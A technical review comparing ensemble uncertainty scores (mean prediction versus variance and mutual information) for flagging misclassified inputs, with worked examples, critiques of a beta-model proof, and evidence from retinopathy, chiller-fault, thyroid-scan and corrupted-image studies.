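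Overconfidence does not affect how well a score ranks errors if it keeps the scores in the same order. If a confidence of 99% really means 80%, and one of 90% really means 65%, the safer prediction still comes first. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any correction that preserves this order does not change which predictions are retained. They also tested temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax and can slightly reorder inputs when there are more than two classes. On CIFAR-100, it made confidence more accurate but barely improved selective prediction. Averaging five networks improved selective prediction the most.

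Ordinary calibration does not guarantee that the mean ranks errors best, because it describes groups of predictions rather than individual ones. For example, suppose an ensemble gives 200 negative answers, all with a mean score of 0.30, and 60 are wrong. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated on this group. Suppose also that its members agree closely on 100 of these inputs, with 20 errors, and disagree on the other 100, with 40 errors. The mean score is the same for all 200 inputs, so its AUROC is 0.50. Ranking by variance puts the riskier half first and gives an AUROC of 0.62.

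Another score can rank errors better than the mean if, among inputs with the same mean, anything else about the input helps predict errors. Rabanser and Papernot describe a similar practical test, in which the ranking has room for improvement if a second model can predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does. Giving that second model both the mean and the variance would show whether the variance helps predict errors beyond what the mean already does.

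Distribution shift makes such failures more likely. The members learned to assign probabilities from the training data, so an average of 0.30 may not carry the same risk for a blurred image as for a sharp one. Rabanser and Papernot compared selective prediction with an ideal order in which every correct prediction comes before every wrong one. Selective prediction fell further short of this ideal as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and the gap was also substantial for cancer detection on tissue images from a different hospital system. Part of the gap comes from errors that no score could predict, so we can't tell from these results how much of it a better ranking would close.

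Heng and Soh provide more direct evidence that other scores can rank errors better than the largest probability. They applied different scores to one fixed image classifier and averaged the AURC over ImageNet and three test sets that mixed ImageNet with shifted images. The largest probability had an AURC of 0.054, compared with 0.041 for the gap between the two largest raw outputs. Adding a measure of distance to correctly and incorrectly classified training images reduced the gap's AURC to 0.039. The gap also did better on unshifted ImageNet (0.023 versus 0.033), so shift alone can't explain why the largest probability did worse. On shifted product reviews, the largest probability did slightly better than the gap.

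None of those scores measures disagreement between members. The experiment shows that the condition for optimality fails in practice, but not that the variance would correct for this. With two classes, even the improvement from the raw-output gap would vanish, because a larger gap always gives a larger softmax probability and the two scores therefore rank inputs identically.

### An imperfect average can still beat the variance

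The four invented inputs from the earlier comparison show why these are separate questions. If the averages are right, the mean score ranks them perfectly. Suppose instead that a shift makes lone dissenters right more often, which raises the risk of the split input from 23% to 40% and leaves the confident, leaning and undecided inputs at 2%, 30% and 50%. The table gives the expected AURC in both cases, averaging over the two possible orders of the confident and undecided inputs, which tie under the variance score:

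| Ordering | Averages are right | Split input is riskier than its average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.148 | 0.194 |
| Variance score | 0.264 | 0.275 |
| Random | 0.263 | 0.305 |
| Best possible | 0.148 | 0.181 |

In the second case, the mean score ranks the split and leaning inputs in the wrong order, so it is no longer optimal. The variance ranks that pair correctly but still does much worse overall because it doesn't distinguish the undecided input from the confident one. Without the undecided input, the variance ranking would be perfect. Which score is better under shift therefore depends on how often each kind of input occurs and on whether the averages are accurate.

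Hofman and colleagues go too far in calling it questionable to evaluate disagreement scores through selective prediction. They argue that total uncertainty is the right criterion, but their proposition identifies the best ranking only for an ensemble whose beliefs are correct. Testing a disagreement score is one way to find out whether an ensemble's beliefs are correct.

### The beta model

Tan and colleagues ask how reliably each score ranks inputs when the ensemble has only a few members. They treat each member's prediction for an input as an independent draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. Its mean and variance are

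μ = α/(α + β)

σ² = μ(1 − μ)/(1 + c), where c = α + β

A larger sum c gives a narrower distribution around the same mean. Tan and colleagues assume that c is the same for every input, so inputs differ only in α. They interpret α as the severity of the case, for example how far an eye disease has progressed.

The analysis then compares two inputs that the ensemble has classified as negative. The milder case has mean μ₁ and the more severe case has mean μ₂, where μ₁ < μ₂ ≤ 0.5. The more severe case is more likely to be a false negative, so it should get the higher uncertainty score. A score misranks the pair if random variation between ensemble members gives the milder case the higher value.

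The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its expected value. The probability of landing at least a distance d away is at most the quantity's variance divided by d². Here the quantity is the severe case's score minus the mild case's score, and its expected value is the gap Δ. Misranking means that the difference has dropped to zero or below, which is at least Δ below its expected value. The two scores vary independently, so

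chance of misranking ≤ (variance of one score + variance of the other)/Δ²

For both the mean and the variance, these sampling variances shrink roughly in proportion to 1/K as the number of members K grows. Tan and colleagues therefore write both limits as 1/(KΔ²) times a constant that they leave unspecified. The gap for the mean score is μ₂ − μ₁. For the variance score it is

(μ₂ − μ₁) × (1 − μ₁ − μ₂)/(1 + c)

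which is always smaller, since the last factor is less than one. A smaller gap gives a higher limit on the chance of misranking. Jin and colleagues repeat the theorem and its full proof for machine faults, and both papers conclude that the mean is likely to be the more robust score.

A corollary shows that in an infinitely large ensemble, which has no sampling noise, the mean and variance rank the negative inputs identically because μ(1 − μ) increases with μ up to μ = 0.5. In this model, the mean's advantage therefore comes entirely from sampling noise in finite ensembles.

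### Gaps in the proof

Comparing upper limits on two scores' error probabilities doesn't show which score makes fewer errors. If one score misranks at most 20% of pairs and another at most 50%, the second could still misrank fewer. Chebyshev's inequality gives particularly loose limits because it has to hold for every possible distribution. To establish that the mean is better, the proof would need a lower limit for the variance score or a direct calculation of both probabilities.

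Comparing the gaps has a separate problem, because the two scores use different scales. Multiplying every variance by 100 makes the gap 100 times as large without changing the ranking. With c = 4 and means of 0.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.2 for the mean score and 0.016 for the variance score. After rescaling, the variance gap is 1.6, so by the same argument variance would now be the more robust score.

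This defect arises because Tan and colleagues replace the numerators in Chebyshev's inequality with unspecified constants. In the original inequality, rescaling a score changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the limit stays the same. In this example, the variance score's limit is 156 times the mean score's when only 1/(KΔ²) is kept, but about 13 times when the numerators are included.

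### A fair comparison within the model

What matters is the size of each gap relative to its own random error. For ten members with c = 4 and means of 0.2 and 0.4, the individual predictions have variances of 0.032 and 0.048. The difference between two averages of ten then has a variance of 0.008 and a standard deviation of 0.089. The corresponding figure for the sample variances depends on the fourth moments of the two beta distributions, and comes to 0.025. Treating both differences as approximately normal gives the following results:

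| | Mean score | Variance score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| Gap divided by standard deviation | 2.24 | 0.63 |
| Chebyshev limit on misranking | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Approximate chance of misranking | 1.3% | 26% |

The mean score ranks errors far better than the variance score, as Tan and colleagues concluded. But their method couldn't have shown this here, because its upper limit on the probability for the variance score is 2.5, which is uninformative when no probability can exceed 1. The variance score would need about 113 ensemble members to be as reliable as the mean score is with ten.

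The variance is least reliable for means near 0.5, where μ(1 − μ) is almost flat. These are the ambiguous cases that a reviewer would most want ranked correctly. For means of 0.4 and 0.5, the same calculation gives a misranking chance of 16% for the mean and 47% for the variance, which is close to random.

The advantage isn't peculiar to these numbers. For a large ensemble and two inputs with nearly equal means, square the gap and divide it by the variance of the difference. The result for the variance score is at most

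[(c + 2)/(2c + 2)]²

times the result for the mean score. This follows from a general inequality between the skewness of a distribution and its fourth moment. The factor is 0.36 at c = 4 and below 1 for every positive c, so in this setting the mean is always the more reliable score. A version of the theorem is therefore true, although it needs a different proof.

### The assumption that decides the result

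Fixing c makes the variance exactly 1/(1 + c) of the total uncertainty for every input. With c = 4, disagreement always makes up a fifth of the total and the members' own uncertainty the other four fifths. The true mean then determines the true variance, so the variance can't add any information.

In a finite ensemble, the sample variance is then a noisier way of estimating the same mean. Under the model, averaging the members' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), works slightly better than averaging their probabilities, because the average log-odds contains all the information about α in the predictions. For the pair above, this lowers the chance of misranking only from 1.3% to 1.2%.

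The four invented inputs could not all occur in such a model. Disagreement makes up 73% of the total uncertainty for the split input, 0.6% for the leaning input and none for the undecided input. The split input would require a parameter sum of about 0.4 and the leaning input a sum of about 180, and no finite sum would give the undecided input zero disagreement.

Jin and colleagues checked the model by drawing histograms of members' predictions for selected inputs and fitting a beta curve to each. A good fit would support the choice of a beta distribution, but it wouldn't show that α + β is the same for every input, because each curve is fitted with its own α and β. The corollary also fits their results poorly, since the mean still clearly outperformed the variance in the retinopathy experiments, even with 50 dropout passes.

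The model's definition of the correct ranking also favors the mean. It ranks inputs by α, which, for a fixed sum, is equivalent to ranking them by the members' expected prediction. The average of an infinitely large ensemble is then correct by definition, and only sampling noise can cause mistakes. If a shift leads most members to give a severe case a low probability, that case counts as mild under this definition. The theorem applies to real errors only if the expected prediction puts inputs in the right order, as the ensemble's beliefs must in Hofman and colleagues' argument.

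If the parameter sum varies between inputs, the variance contains information that the mean lacks. This information improves error detection only if, among inputs with the same mean, those with more disagreement are misclassified more often. That might happen with a kind of fault that was absent from the training data.

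## Why did the mean win on mild cases and the variance on unseen fault types?

In 2020, a research group led from the University of California, Berkeley, published conflicting results about which score finds more missed cases. The mean score found more when a disease or machine fault was mild, while the variance score found more when a whole type of fault was absent from the training data. The studies share authors and a review scheme, and two of them use recordings of the same cooling machine. This overlap makes it easier to work out what changed, but it also means the studies aren't independent evidence.

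### Mild eye disease

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Tan and colleagues trained classifiers to separate grades 2 to 4, which require a referral, from grades 0 and 1. They used 58,125 of the 88,702 images in the Kaggle-DR collection for development and the rest for testing. They also tested the classifiers on Messidor-2, a separate collection of 1,748 images.

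Grades 1 and 2 fall on either side of the referral threshold. The group kept only some of these borderline images in training, from 20% upwards, to imitate a shortage of them, and then tested on all grades. In the companion paper, Jin and colleagues report that ensembles missed almost none of the severe cases, grades 3 and 4. The missed cases are therefore mostly grade 2 images that resemble healthy eyes.

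The study compared stacking, dropout and test-time augmentation ensembles. A stacking ensemble averages five or ten separately trained networks that differ in design, training images, image resolution and length of training. All of these networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, because the group did not manage to train networks from random weights, so this is not a standard deep ensemble.

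A person reviews all positive answers and the flagged negatives. If that person disagrees with the software, a second person decides. The experiment only simulated these reviews, counting a missed case as corrected whenever the score flagged it.

When training included 20% of the borderline images, the stacking ensembles missed about 2,705 Kaggle-DR images that needed a referral. Flagging 5% of the negatives cut that number by 29.08% with the mean score and by 26.14% with the variance score, a difference of about 80 images.

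The 5% is only nominal. The mean score flagged about 2,285 test images and the variance score about 2,162, each over 7% of the test set. Jin and colleagues describe choosing the cut-off on development data, which would explain the excess, since those data contained fewer borderline images. The mean score therefore used more reviews, but a larger share of its flagged images were missed cases, at 35.9% against 31.0% according to the supplement. A longer list usually has a lower share, so the extra reviews don't explain the mean score's advantage. The gap was wider at the nominal 1% setting, at 49.3% against 37.2%.

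The results for the other training sets, all at the 5% setting, show a trend that the paper doesn't discuss:

| Borderline images kept in training | Fall in missed cases, mean score | Fall in missed cases, variance score | Missed cases among flagged images, mean score | Missed cases among flagged images, variance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.1% | 26.1% | 35.9% | 31.0% |
| 40% | 33.0% | 27.6% | 34.8% | 29.7% |
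| 60% | 30.4% | 21.6% | 36.0% | 28.8% |
| 80% | 25.6% | 17.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 14.7% | 37.8% | 26.4% |

The mean score's lead shrank when the members were trained on fewer borderline images, but the variance score never caught up. Part of the trend in the middle columns comes from the length of the lists, because the variance score flagged only 1,159 images in the last row, compared with 1,572 for the mean score. But the gap between the last two columns also shrinks, from 11 percentage points to 5.

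The two scores were also close on Messidor-2, which the classifiers had not seen in training. With 20% of the borderline images kept, missed cases fell by 26.7% with the mean score and 21.0% with the variance score. Most of that difference arose because the mean score flagged about 104 images for review and the variance score only 76. Missed cases made up 66.0% of the images flagged by the mean score and 64.6% of those flagged by the variance score, and at a few other settings the variance score was slightly ahead.

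The mean score also generally led with dropout and test-time augmentation, but the supplement's tables are inconsistent about the size of the effect. For dropout on Kaggle-DR, one table lists about 469 missed cases among the images the mean score flagged. Another shows missed cases falling by only about 59, although the scheme should correct every missed case it flags. The Kaggle-DR figures for stacking ensembles agree to within about 6%, so they are more reliable.

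### What reviewing both lists added

Tan and colleagues also flagged every image that either score had selected. This raised the reduction in missed cases only from 29.08% with the mean score alone to 31.2%, a difference of about 57 images. The gain would have been much larger if the two scores caught different mistakes, especially since the combined list can be longer than either.

By the supplement's counts, the images that the variance score added were no more likely to be missed cases than the next ones on the mean score's list. The variance score added about 284 images that the mean score had not flagged, for a combined list of about 2,569. The 57 additional missed cases were 20% of those 284. A hospital with time for another 284 images could instead continue down the mean score's list. Between the 5% and 10% settings, the mean score flagged about 1,558 more images, and 22% of them were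 missed cases.

Images that only the mean score flagged were a better use of a reviewer's time. There were about 408 of them, and they contained between 137 and 208 missed cases, depending on the table.

We would expect this if an input's variance depends only on its mean, as the group's beta theorem assumes. The two lists would then largely coincide, and about 82% of the images on the mean score's list were also on the variance score's.

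The variance score also selected more healthy eyes (grade 0). They made up 16% of the 10% of Kaggle-DR images with the highest variance scores and 8% of the 10% with the highest mean scores, counting positive and negative answers together.

### Mild faults in a chiller

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a 90-ton chiller, a machine that cools water for air conditioning in large buildings. Engineers had introduced six faults, including a refrigerant leak and blocked condenser tubes, each at four levels of severity. Each input has sixteen values, such as temperatures, pressures and power consumption. The two lowest severities count as mild and belong to the fault class, whereas grade 1 retinopathy belongs to the negative class.

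The group trained ensembles of 5 to 25 decision trees or neural networks and varied the share of mild faults in the training data from none to all. The mean score left fewer missed faults "in general" than the variance, and a larger share of its flagged negatives were faults. Combining the two lists again added little. The paper gives these results only as box plots, so it is hard to say how much better the mean did or where the exceptions lie.

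In the chiller data, both scores can also miss the mildest faults. These faults are so close to normal operation that every ensemble member may place them on the normal side of its boundary, and the mean and the variance are then both low. Jin and colleagues recommend lowering the decision threshold and adding mild faults to the training data, and found that even a few such examples greatly reduced the misses.

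### Fault types missing from the training data

In *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) instead left whole subgroups of faults out of training. They used the same chiller, with its six faults at all four severities, and two other systems. One was an air-handling unit, which regulates and circulates the air in a building, with 25 faults spread over three seasons. The other was a simulated power network, whose faults they grouped in separate experiments by location, by type and by impedance (how strongly the fault resists the current). Each experiment used one left-out subgroup to test unseen faults, for 44 held-out cases in total.

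Tan and colleagues' main proposal is to choose and build the ensemble members by leaving out one known fault type at a time. Ordinary cross-validation instead divides the development data at random, so each part is likely to contain every known fault. Suppose the known faults are A, B and C, and D is unseen. One model trains on normal data, A and B, and the developers check whether it detects C. A second model trains without B, and a third without A. The developers keep the settings that work best across these checks, and the ensemble averages the models from the separate runs.

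This procedure led to fewer missed faults than a single random split or random cross-validation. Averaging the models also worked better than retraining on all the known faults, even though each model in the average was trained on one fewer fault type.

To compare the uncertainty scores, the group used trees and neural networks in ensembles of five or ten, training each member on a random resample of the data. It counted the false negatives that would remain if experts corrected every missed fault that a score flagged. Both scores left fewer missed faults than no review, and the variance score left fewer than the mean score. The paper shows the counts only in plots and doesn't give the size of the difference.

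Those plots cover eight of the 44 held-out cases, including the chiller's refrigerant leak and fouled condenser, a blocked air filter and a stuck cooling valve. In most of the other cases, the ensembles already detected nearly every held-out fault, which Tan and colleagues suggest may be because it resembled a known one. Omitting cases with so few errors is reasonable. The group also chose the eight cases while comparing training methods, before it compared the two scores, so there is no obvious bias towards the variance. Still, the evidence for the reversal comes from a small number of difficult cases.

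A bigger concern is that the mean and variance scores may have flagged different numbers of negatives for review. The held-out-fault study compares them only by the number of missed faults that remain, which a score can lower by flagging more negatives. It defines the share of flagged negatives that were faults, but doesn't use it to compare the two scores. Its cut-offs help by limiting the share of negatives that each score may flag on the development data, but the shares on the test data can still differ, as they did for the retinopathy images.

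If the lists were about equally long, the result matters more than a small difference between two scores would suggest. If the variance score finds more missed faults than the mean score with the same number of reviews, changing the mean score's threshold could not match that without adding reviews.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the result seems to contradict their earlier work. They stress that an unseen fault differs from a mild one and include a sketch of where each might lie, but they leave the reason for the reversal to future research.

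### A low average can hide disagreement

The group did not test the following explanation, which is an inference from these results. A mild fault lies between two conditions the members were trained on, normal operation and the severe form of the same fault. As the fault gets worse, the members' average prediction rises towards the threshold. The members may well disagree, but mostly where the average is already raised, so the variance adds little.

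An unseen fault may lie off to one side, where the training data hardly constrain the members' boundaries. Most members might treat it as normal while one or two classify it as a fault. For example, if nine members predict 0.03 and one predicts 0.73, the average is 0.10. An ordinary reading from a healthy machine could have the same average, with all ten members predicting between 0.06 and 0.14. The mean score would treat the two inputs alike, even though one member rated the first as a probable fault.

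The beta model can describe both kinds of input if its parameter sum, α + β, is allowed to vary. A smaller sum means more widely scattered predictions. The table shows three invented inputs, with a decision threshold of 0.5:

| | Normal reading | Mild fault | Unseen fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction, μ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Parameter sum, α + β | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Mean score, 1 − \|μ − 0.5\| | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
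| Variance of predictions | 0.0018 | 0.0047 | 0.03 |

The mean score clearly separates the mild fault from the normal reading, but it does not separate the unseen fault from the normal reading. The unseen fault's variance is 17 times the normal reading's, so the variance score easily separates those two.

The mild fault also has a higher variance than the normal reading, but this difference is much less reliable in a small ensemble. If we assume the predictions are roughly bell-shaped, the variance of ten members would misorder the two inputs about 8% of the time, while their mean would almost never do so. This small model therefore reproduces both results, with the mean score better on the mild fault and the variance score better on the unseen one.

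The variance score could still fail on unseen faults if no member of a small ensemble happens to differ much from the rest. With a mean of 0.1 and a parameter sum of 2, all the predictions would be below 0.1 about 20% of the time with five members, but only 4% of the time with ten.

### How well the explanation fits

The retinopathy results show that the variance does not always work better on inputs absent from the training data. *Incipient Anomaly Detection with Ensemble Learning* (Jin, 2020), a doctoral dissertation based on the group's papers, reports that the mean score missed fewer cases even when the training data included no images of grades 1 and 2, which lie between healthy eyes and severe disease. Where an unfamiliar input lies seems to matter more than the fact that it is unfamiliar.

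The type of data or model can't account for the reversal either, because the mean score won in the mild-fault study, which used the same chiller, six faults and two types of model. The retinopathy trend also loosely fits the explanation. With fewer borderline images in training, the members' boundaries can differ more, and the variance score came closer to the mean score. But that trend could have other causes, such as changes in the averages themselves.

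When fitting the group's beta curves for the retinopathy images, Jin set α + β to 1 for every image, so the curves can't show whether this sum varies between inputs.

Another plausible explanation, also an inference, is that the ensembles were trained differently. In the held-out-fault study, each model's training data left out a different known fault, but all the models were trained on normal data. That could make them disagree about faults in general while still agreeing about normal readings, which would help the variance score wherever the unseen fault lay. The retinopathy and mild-fault ensembles used ordinary random resamples, so their members had no such built-in differences. If this explanation is right, the variance score's success depends on how the ensemble was trained and might not carry over to a standard one.

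Fault severity could also matter. The mild-fault study covered faults close to normal operation, while the held-out chiller faults included severe ones. A severe fault of an unseen type can be far from all the training data, where the ensemble members' extrapolations can differ most. All the members could still classify a mild fault as normal, even if its type is unseen.

### An experiment to test it

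The most direct test requires only the members' predictions from the existing experiments. Researchers could take the inputs that an ensemble classified as negative, group them by average prediction, and compare the variance for missed faults with the variance for normal readings within each group. If the explanation is right, missed faults of an unseen type will have clearly higher variance than normal readings with the same average, and mild faults of a known type will show little or no difference. If unseen faults show no difference either, the explanation is wrong, and unequal review lists become a more likely reason for the variance score's success.

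A new experiment would be needed to test whether the members' training is responsible. The chiller data would suit it, because both conflicting results include the chiller and ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, sells the recordings. Researchers would train one set of ensembles on random resamples of all the known faults and another by leaving out one known fault type per model. They would test both sets on mild faults of known types and on mild and severe faults of unseen types. The mean and variance scores would have to flag the same number of negatives at every setting, and the results should cover every held-out fault, including the easy ones.

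If the location of the fault explains the result, the variance score should win on unseen types with both sets of ensembles, probably by more when the faults are severe. If it wins only when each model has missed a different fault, the way the group built its ensembles is the better explanation. Ensembles of five would be a poor choice for this test because they can easily lack the one member that recognizes the fault.

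## Which statistic finds more misclassified inputs when the domain changes?

In most direct comparisons, mean scores find more errors than disagreement scores on both familiar and artificially corrupted data. There is much less evidence from real changes of source, such as a new hospital. The variance score did better in the held-out-fault study, though that study's two review lists may have differed in length.

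A fair comparison computes both kinds of score from the same ensemble and tests how well each finds misclassified inputs in data that differ from the training data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) did this with corrupted photographs. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) came close with noisy tabular data. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) compared three scores on familiar scans but tried only one on scans from a new source. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's confidence with the agreement among its repeated outputs, which differs from ensemble disagreement.

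| Study | Shift | Predictions combined | Errors without shift, best score first | Errors under shift, best score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mucsányi and colleagues | Corrupted photographs | 5 networks | Largest average probability, entropy of the average, mutual information, variance | Same order at all five severities |
| Detavernier and De Bock | Noisy, scarce training data | 10 simple classifiers | Entropy of the average, then mutual information, on 12 of 14 datasets | Same order on 13 of 14 datasets |
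| Sadib and colleagues | Scans from another source | 5 networks | Largest average probability, variance, mutual information | Not compared |
| Zheng and colleagues | News and social media | 5 outputs of one model | Whole-output probability, entity probability, agreement | Entity probability, agreement, whole-output probability |

### Familiar data: the thyroid scans

Sadib and colleagues wanted software to suggest which thyroid nodules, or lumps in the thyroid gland, need a biopsy. They used TN5000, a set of 5,000 ultrasound images, 3,574 of which show malignant nodules. They split it into five test sets of 1,000 images. For each test set, they trained a new five-member ensemble on 3,000 of the remaining images. All members started from weights learned on ImageNet but had different random seeds. They calibrated each member separately before computing any scores.

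The table shows how well each score ranked the ensemble's errors, averaged over the five test sets. The AUROC column is converted from AUGRC using the formula given earlier and the ensemble's mean accuracy of 88.8%.

| Score | AURC | AUGRC | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus largest average probability | 0.0310 | 0.0230 | 0.83 |
| Variance | 0.0362 | 0.0262 | 0.80 |
| Mutual information | 0.0450 | 0.0304 | 0.76 |
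| Random order | 0.112 | 0.056 | 0.50 |

The three scores came in the same order on all five test sets, for both AURC and AUGRC. Resampling the images confirmed that mutual information was worse than the other two. The 95% intervals for the AURC of the variance (0.032 to 0.041) and the largest probability (0.027 to 0.035) overlap slightly. But both scores rank the same images, so their consistent order across test sets is better evidence than the overlap.

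*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports a similar gap on unshifted inputs. For both a deep ensemble and the type of ensemble it proposes, the AURC was 0.028 with the largest probability and 0.034 to 0.035 with mutual information.

The gap between variance and mutual information in the thyroid study is more surprising, because mutual information and the standard deviation ranked inputs almost identically in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026). Their Kendall correlation, the share of input pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, was between 0.85 and 0.98. Even at 0.85, the two scores ranked over 92% of pairs in the same order.

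A likely explanation is that mutual information gives extra weight to small differences between confident predictions. In the thyroid study, the most uncertain fifth of images had mutual information above about 0.01, measured with natural logarithms. The members' predictions reach that value with a standard deviation of about 0.07 when their average is 0.5, but need only about 0.03 when it is 0.05. If the averages are calibrated, answers are wrong half the time at an average of 0.5 and only 5% of the time at 0.05. Mutual information would then flag many answers that are probably right, while the variance would behave more like the mean score.

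The differences mattered less in the complete triage scheme. It first sends images with a high uncertainty score to a radiologist. It then suggests no biopsy if the average probability of malignancy is very low, recommends one if it is high, and sends everything in between to the radiologist as well. So even the version based on mutual information relies heavily on the average. The table gives the results when the first step was set to let about 80% of images through:

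| Score used in the first step | Images sent to a radiologist | Malignant nodules with no biopsy suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average probability | 32.3% | 0.14% (about 5) |
| Variance | 30.0% | 0.22% (about 8) |
| Mutual information | 31.1% | 0.39% (14) |

The confidence intervals overlap widely in both columns. The largest probability led to about three fewer missed cancers than the variance but about 116 more reviews, so this comparison doesn't show that either is better for a clinic.

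### Corrupted photographs

Mucsányi and colleagues built an ensemble of five ResNet-50 image classifiers and tested it on ImageNet photographs artificially corrupted at five levels of severity. A single network classified 78.5% of the original photographs correctly, but accuracy typically fell below 25% at the highest severity.

The benchmark includes many ways of combining several predictions into one score. Of the four scores in the overview table, one minus the largest average probability detected the ensemble's errors best, both on the original photographs and at every severity. The entropy of the average came next, then mutual information, then the variance. The benchmark shows these results as bar charts, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

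The order was also the same when only half the photographs were corrupted. This mixture gives disagreement a better chance, because corrupted photographs are misclassified more often and a score can find more errors just by detecting corruption. Disagreement can be better at detecting novel inputs, as it was for hospital patients in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), but here it was not better at finding errors.

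Part of the reason may be that disagreement closely followed the members' uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues compared mutual information with average member entropy for 12 methods that produce several predictions per input, including the ensemble. The rank correlation between the two on the original photographs was at least 0.78 for every method, and corrupting the photographs lowered it only slightly. This resembles the beta model, in which the variance adds no information beyond the mean.

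The training method may also have reduced disagreement between the networks. Every network in the benchmark started from the same pretrained weights and then trained for another 50 passes through ImageNet. Networks that start from the same weights tend to stay more alike than those that start from different random weights. Variance might be a better uncertainty score in a more varied ensemble, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

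The type of model matters too. HET-XL is a single network that predicts a distribution over the features just before its output layer, then samples from it to get many predictions. Most scores detected its errors about equally well. At the highest severity, mutual information was just behind the largest average probability, while the variance was still near the bottom. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore advise choosing a score by testing it on the task rather than by what it is supposed to measure.

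The ensemble also did not always rank its errors better than a single network. On sets containing only corrupted photographs, the ensemble's best score had a lower AUROC than the single network's from the second severity upwards. This doesn't make the ensemble less useful, because the two make different mistakes and the errors that remain after averaging may be harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble had the highest AUROC of all the methods at the first four severities.

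### Noisy tables of data

Detavernier and De Bock used 14 small datasets on subjects such as credit applications, heart disease and solar flares. Their main classifier was naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent once the class is known. They trained ten versions on random resamples of the data and computed the mutual information and the entropy of the average prediction. They then tested how well these scores detected the errors of a separate classifier trained on all the training data, which is a slightly different task from detecting the ensemble's own errors.

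To create a shift, each feature value in the training data was replaced with a wrong one 20% of the time, while the test data stayed clean. The training set was also cut to 50 examples. The metric is the accuracy of the retained predictions, averaged over all retention rates, so higher is better. Results under noise are averaged over seven random draws.

The counts and differences below are calculated from their published results. They include generative forests, which are related to random forests and were left out of the comparison across all datasets under noise.

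| Classifier and data | Entropy of the average better | Mutual information better | Average lead of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, original data | 12 datasets | 1 dataset | 0.016 |
| Naive Bayes, noisy and scarce data | 13 datasets | 1 dataset | 0.008 |
| Generative forests, original data | 8 datasets | 6 datasets | −0.007 |

(On one dataset, the two scores tied for naive Bayes without noise.)

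Five of the 13 wins under noise were by about 0.002 or less, too little to mean much individually. But if the two scores were equally good, the same one would rarely win on 13 of 14 datasets. Some of the datasets are closely related, such as two on student grades, so the 13 wins are somewhat weaker evidence than they would be if the datasets were all unrelated.

The forest results show that the mean can do worse than mutual information even without a shift. Mutual information scored about 0.06 higher on the two student datasets and 0.04 higher on the breast cancer data. The single forest's confidence did even worse than the mean on all three. We would expect this if the predicted probabilities were poor, since the theoretical case for the mean assumes that they rank inputs correctly.

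Mutual information also looks much better against a single classifier's confidence (its largest probability) than against the ensemble's average. With naive Bayes, it beat the single classifier's confidence on 3 of 14 datasets without noise and on 9 of 14 with noise. But the entropy of the average, which needs the same ten classifiers, beat the single classifier's confidence on 12 of 14. Someone who compared only mutual information and the single classifier's confidence would miss this and conclude that disagreement detects errors better under shift.

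Detavernier and De Bock's own score measures how much the classifier's internal probabilities can change before its answer changes. It outperformed all of these scores on 9 of the 14 datasets under noise, so it captured information about errors that neither the average nor the disagreement did.

### Disagreement helps as part of the total

The two studies also agree on a smaller point that neither discusses. The entropy of the average prediction equals the members' average entropy plus the mutual information, which measures their disagreement. Comparing the entropy of the average with the average entropy therefore shows whether including disagreement helps find misclassified inputs.

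On the original ImageNet photographs, the average entropy of the ensemble members ranked errors better alone than with mutual information added. Adding mutual information improved the ranking at all five severities of corruption. The pattern was similar on tabular data with naive Bayes, where adding mutual information helped on 8 of 14 datasets without noise. With noise, it helped on 13 and made no difference on the other.

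Disagreement therefore seems to become more informative under shift, but it is a poor substitute for the mean score, which already includes it. These comparisons can't show whether disagreement should have more weight than the mean score gives it.

The mean score may also suit corruption better than other kinds of shift. As a photograph of a dog becomes more blurred, the members' average probability for "dog" should fall and the prediction should become less certain. That resembles the mild faults, where the mean score also did better. A breed missing from the training photographs could be more like an unseen fault, with most members confidently wrong and one or two right. Testing on unseen subgroups of known classes would show whether the variance score's success with faults extends to images. The comparison between corruption and mild faults is an inference that neither study tested.

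### Scans from another source

The thyroid study included a more realistic shift. Sadib and colleagues trained a final five-member ensemble on TN5000 and applied it, without changing any setting, to 614 images from a separate collection, TN3K. The two collections come from different sources, and the group cropped the images around each nodule differently. Malignant nodules appear in 38% of the TN3K images, compared with 71% of the TN5000 images.

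On the new images, the ensemble's AUROC for separating malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.938 to 0.787, and its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 66.8%. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

Sadib and colleagues tested only the scheme based on mutual information on TN3K, so their results can't show which of the three uncertainty scores finds more errors after this shift. The AUROC of 0.787 measures how well the ensemble recognizes malignancy, not how well a score detects the ensemble's mistakes.

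Disagreement did increase on the TN3K images. The first step of the scheme, set to let half of the TN5000 images through, let through only 20.5% of the TN3K images. After the second step, the scheme answered 100 images automatically and was wrong on 22 of them, all benign nodules for which it recommended a biopsy. This error rate is lower than the ensemble's 33.2% on all the images, but the scheme achieved it by sending 83.7% of the images to a radiologist.

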